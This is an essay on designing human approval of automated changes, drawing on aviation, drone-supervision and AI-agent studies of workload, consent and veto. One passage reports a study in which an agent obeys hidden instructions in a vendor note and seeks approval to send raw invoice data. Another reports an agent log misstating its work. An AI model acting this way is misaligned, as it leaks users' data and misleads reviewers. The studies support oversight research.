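Pilots of older aircraft scanned all their instruments in a regular pattern. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This is a sensible way to handle more data than anyone can read, but pilots can miss effects they did not expect. If a pilot expects a command to have effects A and B and the automation produces only A, the check for B fails. If it produces A, B and C, both checks succeed, and the pilot has no reason to look for C.

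A second person may not notice what the first one misses. Many airlines have the other pilot confirm what the first one enters, but Olson reports that this catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in much the same way. If neither pilot expects the restrictions to vanish, no one checks that they are still there.

Software agents can fail in the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies such failures and includes "boundary violation", in which the agent does more than the user asked or goes beyond what the user thought they had allowed.

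Time pressure weakens even the checks that people know to make. Olson cites a review of research which found that people making hurried decisions use less of the available information, or use it more shallowly, and tend to stick to one strategy. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 accepted an unexpected straight-in approach to Cali, Colombia, which left them short of time. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer. In its database, "R" stood for a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. They were also unsure of their position, partly because the computer had removed some waypoints from the display after the change, and the aircraft hit the terrain.

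### What happens when the clearance loads itself

Data link lets a pilot load a clearance into the flight computer with one button press, which saves typing and prevents typing errors. The pilot still has to approve the change, but no longer has to handle each number.

In Olson and Sarter's experiment, pilots with automatic loading knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, they tried to troubleshoot the autopilot and were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, because they did not know their altitude well enough to see that the clearance was the problem. The FAA likewise warns in its human factors design standard that users need an active part in the work to stay aware of a system's state.

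An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) had nine airline pilots fly simulated descents and gave them a mix of good and faulty clearances. Some of the faulty clearances led into thunderstorms. Others sent the aircraft to the wrong airport or to a point on the approach to a different runway. The pilots detected 64% of these routing errors when clearances were loaded into the flight computer automatically, compared with 42% when they entered them by hand. Hahn and Hansman think typing left the pilots with less attention for where the clearance would take them.

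That difference rests on only 52 faulty clearances, too few to confirm it statistically. The simulator's keypad unit also differed from the one the pilots used at work, which may have made manual entry unusually distracting. Still, the results of the two experiments could both hold, because Hahn and Hansman's pilots had to judge the overall route, whereas spotting the impossible descent required pilots to know their altitude at that moment. Olson notes that automation can free pilots to think about the route while weakening their grasp of the details. If clearances load automatically, the request could therefore show the current altitude next to the new one. Having pilots read the clearance back aloud may also help, as it seemed to in Hahn and Hansman's automated conditions, though those numbers were small too.

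### What a request has to show

These failures suggest five things that an approval request should contain. The runway change could produce a request like this:

| Part of the request | For the runway change | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | 14,000 feet, descending, approach to 27 Left | Agreeing to a "descent" that is really a climb |
| Proposed state | Approach to 27 Right | Agreeing to a different runway from the one intended |
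| Side effects | Deletes two altitude restrictions, at 10,000 and 6,000 feet | Agreeing to more than the operator knows |
| Reason | Controller's new clearance; the computer assumes a new descent profile | Accepting an assumption that does not fit the situation |
| Time left | Answer before the next waypoint, or the present approach stays | Rushing an answer that could wait, or missing one that could not |

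Olson argues that automation should show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, and should use colour or sound to draw attention to the items that matter. In a study he cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that did not account for where a storm was heading. A useful explanation would therefore also include what the automation left out.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an agent's action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An operator can reasonably spend less time on a change that is easy to reverse, so an approval request should show how easily the change can be undone.

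The case for showing the time left is more indirect, resting on the harm that time pressure does and on accidents in which automation reached its limits without warning. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine off San Francisco, and the autopilot applied increasing force to keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed. This was hard to see on the displays. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, they were surprised by how much force they needed, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. A countdown would warn the operator of such a limit, but it might also rush them into approving the change.

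An operator's ability to judge a request depends on its form as well as its content. Hahn and Hansman delivered clearances by voice, as text, or as a route drawn on the navigation display, which also showed the weather radar picture. With the drawn route, pilots recognised every clearance into a thunderstorm as soon as they received it. They recognised 52% at once with text and 56% with voice, and caught nearly all the rest before the end of the procedure. Across all the errors, the pilots eventually detected 91% with graphics, 78% with text and 76% with voice, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference. The immediate advantage of graphics makes sense, because the pilots could see the proposed route and the storm in one place and did not have to combine them in their heads.

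### When more information helps

A longer request does not always lead to better decisions. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A software agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong, and the participants accepted or rejected each one. The main measure of complacency was how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

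In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route but none of their own about the alternative. Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacent acceptance, but when Wright and colleagues added information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again and performance fell. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect. Individual differences had more influence. So an explanation can make up for missing facts, but an operator who already has the facts may gain little from it, and information that is hard to interpret can do harm.

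*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval requests from AI agents that work with email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. As with the runway change, the request omits information the reviewer needs to judge it, in this case how the agent made the file.

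Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. Each person used one of four kinds of request:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's original rule and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
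| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

With a short description, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Between the shortest request and the best one, unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points and legitimate approvals by about 6. The reviewers had therefore become better at telling good requests from bad ones, and were not simply refusing more of everything. The improvement had a cost, since each decision took twice as long and the workload score rose by more than half. (How such costs add up over many requests is a matter for the next section.)

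Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. The last version took all its facts from the full log and joined them in one statement. For the invoices, the statement was that the attachment came from raw rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the rule, and could open the log entries behind the statement. After statistical adjustment, this version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the benefit of organising the facts is plausible but uncertain. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, there was no benefit, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

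### When it only raises confidence

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the stated consequence was always correct, but a real system has to work it out. When they tested their monitoring software separately on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead people to approve something unsafe, and they want a study that tests this deliberately.

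*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who checked the finished work of an AI agent that browses the web for its user. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. A description of an action is weak evidence if it comes from the same system that made the mistake, which is why Hossain and colleagues took their descriptions from a separate record of what the agent did.

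Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and set out the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it and an ordinary step-by-step display to judge whether answers were correct. The marks followed the agent's reasoning, so the display showed a green tick beside any requirement that the agent wrongly concluded it had met.

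Participants who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These figures are rough because there were only twelve participants, but they are what one would expect if people treated the ticks as evidence.

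In an earlier study in the same series, people who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants detected 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks were not evenly balanced between the displays. A sensible plan can still go wrong in one step, so a request that mainly explains the plan may persuade the operator to agree without helping them find the error.

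People also tend to check what is easy to check. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 11 of 16 participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand, and 12 worried about missing errors they would have caught doing the work themselves. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also often checked the arithmetic but missed errors elsewhere. One participant in the earlier study ranked the list of requirements first because it included what the agent seemed unable to find, whereas the flowchart and a third display made the result look more certain than it was.

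## How approval requests add to workload

People took about 33 seconds to answer a request in the best of the formats that Hossain and colleagues tested. An operator who got one such request every minute would spend more than half their time answering them, and most operators also have other work to do.

### Three measures of workload

Workload is the demand that a set of tasks places on a person's limited ability to perceive, think and act. Researchers often measure it as utilisation, the share of working time in which the operator is busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) counts perceiving and thinking as busy time along with acting. Because a computer cannot log thoughts, experimenters in practice list the activities that count. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*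 (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators counted as busy while they created search tasks, identified targets, approved weapon launches, exchanged messages with a command centre or reviewed a new plan. Time spent studying the map counted as idle.

People can also rate their own workload, for example on a scale from 1 to 5 after each mission. A rating can capture strain that logs don't record, but a single rating for a fifteen-minute mission doesn't show how high the workload was during the worst thirty seconds.

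Another way to measure workload is to give the person a less important secondary task. If their answers to it become slow or wrong, the main task has probably used up their spare capacity. Cummings and Mitchell, for instance, had operators who were controlling four drones also answer questions from simulated commanders. However, the secondary task itself adds to the workload.

These measures can give different results. A pilot who stares at an alarming display for a minute without touching anything has low logged utilisation but may well report a high workload.

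### Adding up the time

Suppose a request arrives every *T* seconds and takes *h* seconds to handle, while other tasks take up a share *U*₀ of the operator's time. Total utilisation is then

*U* = *U*₀ + *h* / *T*

The table shows an invented example in which each review takes 10 seconds and other tasks take up 45% of the operator's time.

| One request every | Time spent on requests | Total utilisation | Longest review that keeps the total at 70% |
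|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 33% | 78% | 7.5 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 22% | 67% | 11 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8% | 53% | 30 seconds |

The last column uses a ceiling of 70% busy time, which is common in research on drone operators. Cummings and Mitchell write that people who are busy for more of the time than that perform significantly worse. They cite several studies, including a 2007 paper by Cummings and Guerlain on how many autonomous vehicles one operator can supervise. By that standard, an interval of 30 seconds is too short and one of 45 seconds leaves almost no margin. The ceiling is a rule of thumb and depends on which activities the experimenter counts as busy, so a designer should give little weight to the difference between 67% and 71%.

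Delays can build up well below 100% utilisation because tasks arrive unevenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the effect. In its simplest model, tasks arrive at random, and most are short but a few are long. A new task then waits an average of *h* × *U* / (1 − *U*) seconds, where *h* is the average task time in seconds and *U* is utilisation. If the average task takes ten seconds, the wait is 10 seconds at 50% utilisation, 23 seconds at 70% and 90 seconds at 90%. Requests that come at regular intervals would wait somewhat less, but their delay also grows faster and faster as the operator approaches full utilisation.

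By the same calculation, an operator whose time is already 45% taken has 25% left before reaching the 70% ceiling. That is enough to answer one of Hossain and colleagues' short descriptions, at 16 seconds each, about every 65 seconds, or one request in their best version about every 133 seconds. Better requests therefore have to be less frequent, unless the operator's other work is reduced. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were judging office tasks, and a trained drone operator's times would differ.

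### Vehicles that wait for the operator

While the operator is busy with one vehicle, others may be waiting. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out (FO) for the number of vehicles that one person can control effectively. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to bring performance back up.

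FO = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can operate alone for 80 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can handle four other such drones during those 80 seconds, for a fan-out of 5.

This formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell object that people solve complex problems one at a time, so a second drone has to queue. An operator who has lost track of the situation may not even know that a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the formula:

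FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example also waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

An approval rule can change every term in this formula. If a vehicle needs consent for more kinds of change, it needs a person more often, so its neglect time gets shorter. A more detailed request lengthens the interaction time, and any request the operator doesn't answer at once adds waiting time.

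To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. The drones waited for three reasons:

- The operator was working on the drone's problem (82 seconds on average).
- The operator was busy with another drone (35 seconds).
- The operator had not noticed that the drone needed anything (264 seconds).

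Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in sessions with seven replanning events and 72% in sessions with thirteen. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of wait only when the operator was not doing another task. Logged utilisation would therefore have been low during the waits that made up most of the drones' lost time.

An approval request can shorten a wait that the operator has not noticed, but only if the automation has detected the problem. In the experiment, people sometimes forgot to attack a target and left the drone circling, and a prompt might have reminded them.

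When the formula included the measured waits, predicted capacity in the busier sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operator had. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Operators using that version still missed problems with routes and schedules.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each display. The formula also has a problem, because queues grow with the number of vehicles, so a waiting time measured with four drones will probably underestimate the wait with eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and warn against applying their numbers to other settings.

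### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

The drone missions described so far mixed many kinds of work. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied the rate of requests directly in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Their operators supervised a simulated team of different unmanned vehicles that searched an area for hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones.

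The planning software could produce a new plan within seconds, but the experimenters let it prompt the operator only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When it rated a new plan better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could open a comparison of the two plans, then accept the new one, reject it or try to change it. Meanwhile, the vehicles kept working through the last approved list of tasks. They could swap those tasks among themselves without approval, so the operator approved the team's tasks but not which vehicle did each one.

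More frequent prompts raised utilisation and lowered the performance of the whole system. About 35% of the participants reported frustration with the planning software.

Some operators reviewed a new plan when the software prompted them, but at least a third largely ignored the preset intervals. These operators had a higher workload and worse results. According to Cummings and colleagues, they also called up new plans in rapid succession on their own initiative, and so did more replanning work.

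Participants chose whether to follow the prompts, so other differences between them may explain both their choices and their results. An operator would therefore not necessarily improve just by obeying the prompts. Participants with video game experience tended to work more closely with the software and performed better, while negative attitudes towards drones were associated with poor performance.

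Following a prompt also meant looking at the new plan, but not necessarily agreeing to it. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, used the same simulator to run a test mission in which an "obedient" operator accepted every proposed schedule and never tried to improve one. The vehicles searched 56.2% of the area. In an earlier experiment under the same conditions, ordinary operators had averaged 61.7%, and the high performers among them 76.6%. The last figure is bound to be high because it covers only the operators who did best. Still, it suggests how much a mission can gain when an operator spends time on plans, and how much it could lose if a busy operator saved that time by accepting every plan.

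The gamers were ready to work with the software, but Clare also found that they tended to trust it too much. In a further experiment, gamers primed to trust it less achieved 10% better system performance than gamers primed to trust it more.

### A dial for the prompt rate

If a fixed rate of prompts suits some operators badly, letting them choose their own may help. Clare and colleagues added a dial to the simulator so that operators could set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off. Twenty-nine operators each flew three fifteen-minute missions, one starting with the dial at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120, in varying order.

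The operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%). Those who used it averaged between two and three changes per mission. The starting value strongly influenced the interval they ended up with.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the average interval in force | Mean self-rated workload (1–5) | Mission results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 2.83 | Fewest targets found, least time spent tracking them |
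| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 2.69 | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 2.76 | More targets found and more tracking than with a 30-second start |

(The average interval gives each setting a weight for the time it was in force. An operator who spent five minutes at 30 seconds and ten minutes at 120 would have an average of 90. The figures leave out missions in which the operator switched the prompts off.)

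Neither utilisation nor self-rated workload differed significantly between the three starting values. Because a shorter fixed interval had raised utilisation in the 2010 experiment, Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators regulate their own workload. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it compares two experiments rather than groups with and without a dial in the same experiment. Twelve of the operators who started at 30 seconds never touched the dial in that mission, so they did not use it to reduce their workload. With 29 people, the statistical test could also have missed a real difference in workload.

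The starting prompt interval had no significant effect on how often operators opened the plan comparison, on average, or on how busy they were. Yet starting at 30 seconds led to fewer targets found and less tracking. One possible reason is that a sound and a green button every 30 seconds can pull attention away from the map even if the operator does not respond, and the log of busy time would not record that distraction. The dial did not improve performance overall, and Clare and colleagues suggest that deciding on the right prompt rate may have had hidden drawbacks.

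The dial's starting value may matter more to a designer than the dial itself, since many people will leave it unchanged, but the right value is less clear. In a conference paper on the dial, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) reported that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. It probably destroyed more because the vehicles work only on tasks the operator has approved, so a new attack has to wait for the next review. The best rate then depends on whether quick attacks or steady tracking matters more for the mission. Very long intervals are also a problem because operators generally could not bring themselves to wait the full 120 seconds, possibly out of boredom.

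### The cost of an interruption

A person who turns to an approval request has to remember or work out what the vehicle was doing, and then find their place in the previous task again. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it because their software recorded which drone a person clicked on, but not when the person understood its situation again.

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues had nine students each supervise four simulated drones for 35 minutes. They interrupted each student six times, sending them to another room for about two minutes to find streets and buildings on an online map. When the students came back, something had changed that required a decision. Three of the decisions were simple, with only one sensible action, and three were complex, with the best action depending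 on what had happened in the meantime.

In one complex case, a threat area had appeared on a drone's route, and the operator could send the drone around it to the north or the south. Both routes looked possible on the current map, but the threat had been moving south during the interruption, so north was the better choice. An approval request that showed only the threat's current position would leave out the movement that made north better.

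The time people took to recover depended on how difficult the decision was. Scott and colleagues also gave some participants a timeline of recent events and a way to replay them. People with this aid detected 90% of the events they had missed while away, compared with 75% for people without it. They also tended to recover faster in complex cases, particularly when they could jump straight to single events instead of watching an animation, but the aid did not help them make better decisions in those cases. After simple changes, the aid seemed to slow people down because they looked through the timeline before doing something obvious. Several participants found it cluttered. The study had only nine participants, so most of these differences are only trends.

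A prompt on the same screen is a lighter interruption than two minutes in another room, but short interruptions can still add up when they are frequent. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, cite an estimate that office workers spend up to a quarter of the day recovering from interruptions or switching between tasks.

If getting back into the previous task adds five seconds to each ten-second review, one request every 45 seconds takes up 33% of the operator's time instead of the 22% calculated earlier, and the total rises from 67% to 78%. Grouping requests would reduce this extra time. Three separate reviews would take 45 seconds, while three in a row with one return to the previous task would take 35. However, the first of the three changes would have to wait for the others, and an operator might examine a group of requests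 less carefully than a single one.

### Requests that arrive at busy moments

An operator's average workload can be low over a shift even if requests sometimes arrive faster than the operator can handle them. If five requests arrive together and each takes ten seconds to handle, the last one waits 40 seconds, even if the operator has nothing else to do for the rest of the hour.

Requests are likely to cluster like this because the events that make automation propose a change often create other work for the operator too. A new threat area can disrupt the routes of several drones at once, and the operator has to approve the new routes while also checking targets and answering headquarters. The crew at Cali likewise had more to enter and check when they had less time.

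Alarms can cause the same problem. Dorneich and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Woods, describe nuisance alarms that warn of something irrelevant to the current situation. These often sound when workload is high and the person is least able to spare the attention needed to work out whether the alarm matters.

Even software meant to spread out the operator's work can add to it. One display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment predicted when several drones would need the operator at once, highlighted those periods and recommended changes to the attack schedule. Following a recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another. Operators with this display fixated on the predicted bottlenecks and kept trying to perfect the schedule. They lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the mission, when several difficult replanning tasks came up. In the busier sessions,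 their drones queued as long as those of operators who had only a table of text.

A system could instead hold back a request until the operator has time for it. Dorneich and colleagues tested this with radio messages to soldiers. Participants wore sensors that recorded brain activity and heartbeat, and a computer in a backpack used the readings to estimate whether their workload was high. If it was, the system sent low-priority messages as text to a handheld device for the soldier to read later. High-priority messages still came over the radio, after a louder and more noticeable tone.

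The system improved performance on the main task when people were overloaded, but they were less aware of the secondary tasks. In tests with people on the move, the workload estimate was correct between 70% and 95% of the time.

An approval request is harder to postpone than an informational radio message because the change can't happen until the operator answers. The operator could take five minutes to approve a route that saves a little fuel, but not a descent that needs to start now. The system would need to calculate how long the present course remains acceptable, and update or withdraw requests that go out of date in the queue. Otherwise, an operator returning to the queue may approve a plan for a situation that no longer exists.

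### Self-driving vehicles and AI agents

A team led by Coventry University looked for a similar limit in people who supervise self-driving vehicles remotely and step in if something goes wrong. The team concluded that one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles, as Moran reported in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (2025). Stewart Birrell, a professor at the university, said five was enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

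That number applies to monitoring and occasional intervention. If each vehicle also needed approval for every unusual manoeuvre, its neglect time would be shorter and one person could probably manage fewer vehicles.

For AI agents, Hossain and colleagues measured one of the inputs to the fan-out formula, the time to review a request. Their volunteers did not have to supervise several agents at once, so the experiment did not measure waiting time or the time lost switching between agents. A calculation with assumed values shows how much these delays could matter. If an agent works for ten minutes between requests and each review takes 33 seconds, the basic formula gives a fan-out of about 19. If the user also needs a minute to recall what the agent was doing, and each request waits two minutes before the user gets to it, the fan-out falls to about 4.

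## Approval compared with veto and with automation acting alone

When requests wait minutes for an answer, an obvious remedy is to let the automation go ahead unless somebody stops it. Proposals that nobody examines then take effect, whereas under management by consent they do not. If operators examined every proposal in time, both rules would lead to the same changes.

### What happens when nobody answers

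| | Consent | Veto with notice | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of silence | The present course continues | The change goes ahead when the notice runs out | The change has already gone ahead |
| What an inattentive operator loses | Good changes, or time | The chance to stop bad changes | The chance to undo bad changes early |
| Delay before a change | However long the operator takes | The notice period at most | None |

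A veto sometimes saves little time compared with approval. By the estimate in the previous section, an operator who is busy 70% of the time with ten-second tasks starts on a new request after about 23 seconds and finishes it after 33, so a 30-second veto window would save about three seconds. It would save far more when the operator has overlooked something, since the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment then waited 264 seconds on average. But in those cases the change would take effect without anyone checking it.

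A simple calculation can show which default does less harm. Suppose a share *p* of the automation's proposals is bad, and the operator examines a share *q* of all proposals in time. A bad change that goes ahead costs *B*, and a good change that doesn't go ahead costs *G*. The proposals that the operator examines turn out the same under both rules. The others have an average cost, per proposal made, of:

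- (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) × *G* under consent, because good changes don't happen
- (1 − *q*) × *p* × *B* under exception, because bad changes do

Consent is therefore the cheaper default when *B*/*G* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Share of proposals that are bad | Consent is cheaper if a bad change costs more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times as much as a missed good one |
| 5% | 19 times as much |
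| 1% | 99 times as much |

The share that the operator examines, *q*, cancels out of the comparison. An inattentive operator makes the choice of default matter more, but does not change which default is right. The calculation leaves out the time operators spend answering and assumes they are equally careful under both rules, although people may approve from habit under consent or stop looking under exception.

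Timeouts can blur the difference between consent and veto, because a "consent" request that goes ahead after 30 seconds of silence is really a veto. Under a true consent rule, if nobody answers, the system can still repeat the request more loudly, pass it to a colleague or move to a safe state, as the HAVEit car did by stopping. The best default can also change while a request is waiting, as it does when an airliner is overdue to descend.

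### Drones that fire unless someone objects

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators supervise up to four simulated vehicles in a search for targets, using manual control, consent or exception, and varied the accuracy of the computer's advice. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) adds that the operators also understood the situation best under consent, but that a follow-up study in 2004 found no difference.

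Cummings and Mitchell's own results come from the four-drone experiment described in the previous section, in which three people used each version of the display:

| Version | What the display offered | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of text | The operator |
| Passive | A coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule | The operator |
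| Super-active | The timeline, and a box announcing each action up to 30 seconds ahead | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

Operators earned points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for attacking the wrong targets, letting drones take hits and bringing them home late. In the calmer sessions, the four versions scored about the same. In the busier sessions, the active version scored lowest, and the other three did not differ statistically.

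Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) reported the experiment more fully in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. They found that the veto version performed best on several measures. Its operators had less to do and seemed to understand current events better, but were no better at predicting what would come next.

However, drones in the veto version destroyed more friendly targets. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target in a chat message, and the operator then had to make sure no drone attacked it. Across all twelve operators, drones destroyed eight targets wrongly, seven of them in the busier sessions. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that operators with the veto version were content to let the computer fire and did not check each attack against the latest orders. They see this as possible automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated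 recommendation without adequately checking other evidence.

That explanation is plausible, but operators using the manual version also destroyed more wrong targets than those using the passive and active versions. They fired every weapon themselves, so automation bias cannot explain their mistakes. They may have missed the messages while they were busy. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant, and eight errors are too few to tell these explanations apart.

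The experiment is also a poor test of consent, because it compares a veto with firing by hand. In none of the versions did the computer propose a shot and wait for approval. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest to consent and conclude that operators performed worst under consent. But that version proposed changes to the schedule, and its operators did badly because they became fixated on perfecting the schedule.

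The study does show how overload could make a veto ineffective. Some overloaded operators stopped attending to one or more drones. One operator who worked on only two at a time missed three targets, while another who tried to manage all four missed six and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes. A neglected drone misses its target if the operator has to fire the weapons, but under the veto rule it could attack without anyone having checked the order. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the veto rule, known as management by exception, may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for missions such as reconnaissance.

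### Pilots who could only watch

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared approval with automation that offered no veto at all. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they had to follow a path through the sky, correct any warning lights and gauges that went out of range, and attack targets on the ground. The pilots always did the first two jobs by hand. They attacked targets in three ways:

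- In manual trials, the pilot found and identified the target, chose the weapon and fired.
- Under partial automation, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot checked both before firing.
- Under full automation, the computer did everything, including firing.

Pilots followed the path most accurately under full automation and least accurately in the manual trials. (Hancock reports average errors of 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated trials, which would mean the opposite. His text and graph caption consistently describe automation as more accurate, so the two numbers are probably swapped.) But pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds) than under full automation (3.81 seconds). Neither time differed significantly from the time in the manual trials.

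Pilots' workload ratings did not differ between any of the conditions, although Hancock had expected full automation to feel more stressful because pilots would be responsible for shots they could not control. He suggests that trial length may have hidden a difference, since manual trials lasted four minutes and automated ones six.

In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. Under full automation, the pilots noticed the error in every case but one. They could only report it afterwards, whereas under partial automation a pilot who noticed could withhold the shot. The result shows that monitoring is of little use, even by an attentive operator, if the operator cannot stop the machine.

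These pilots had good reason to pay attention because Hancock had told them he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Targets also appeared about once a minute, so the pilots' attention had little time to drift.

Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of the final release. The response times support this only weakly, because the pilots responded to the gauges half a second faster but flew less accurately. He accepts that this trade-off is hard to judge outside a particular mission. The wrong-weapon result seems to be better evidence, although it comes from one planted error per trial.

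### Why the results differ

One reason is how success was measured. A mission score combines outcomes that an operator might never want to trade against each other, such as hitting a target on time and sparing a friendly one. If the penalty for a wrong shot had been much larger, the veto version in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment might have come last. How well Hancock's full automation did likewise depends on whether accurate flying or quick responses to the gauges matters more.

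The value of consent also depends on how reliable the automation is, as the earlier calculation shows. Ruff and colleagues varied the accuracy of the computer's advice, so their operators sometimes had the chance to catch a mistake before it took effect. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the computer applied its firing rules correctly but did not take account of orders that arrived by chat, so it was reliable only until the orders changed. A designer who measures reliability only under stable orders will therefore underestimate the value of consent.

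In the drone experiment, the four versions scored alike until the operators came under time pressure. When an operator has more vehicles, requests wait longer for consent, and more veto periods run out before the operator looks at the request. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, compared consent and exception at several numbers of vehicles per operator because they expected the best number to depend on the level of automation. Porat and colleagues found that one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 unmanned aircraft but could control the missions and cameras of only three. A rule requiring consent for every camera movement would presumably reach its limit with far fewer vehicles than one requiring consent only for a change of mission.

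Some of the disagreement may also be chance. A single unusually good or bad operator can shift the average of a group of three.

### What the operator adds to the planner

Waiting for consent makes sense only if the operator improves on what the automation would do alone. Cummings, How and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, a simulator study that prompted operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The vehicles divided the approved tasks by bidding for them, and operators could add areas to search.

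Nine of the study's 31 participants had worked with the planner at the prompted times. These "collaborators" changed about 30% of its plans. As in Clare's test, the study compared them with a single "obedient" operator. The operator in this study flew 27 missions, accepted each plan within about half a second and never added a search.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
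|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompt interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Keeping track of targets already found | No detectable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Human judgement therefore helped decide where to search and when to search an area again. The planner could do rapid calculations, such as tracking moving targets, without human help, so waiting for consent would delay that work and not improve it.

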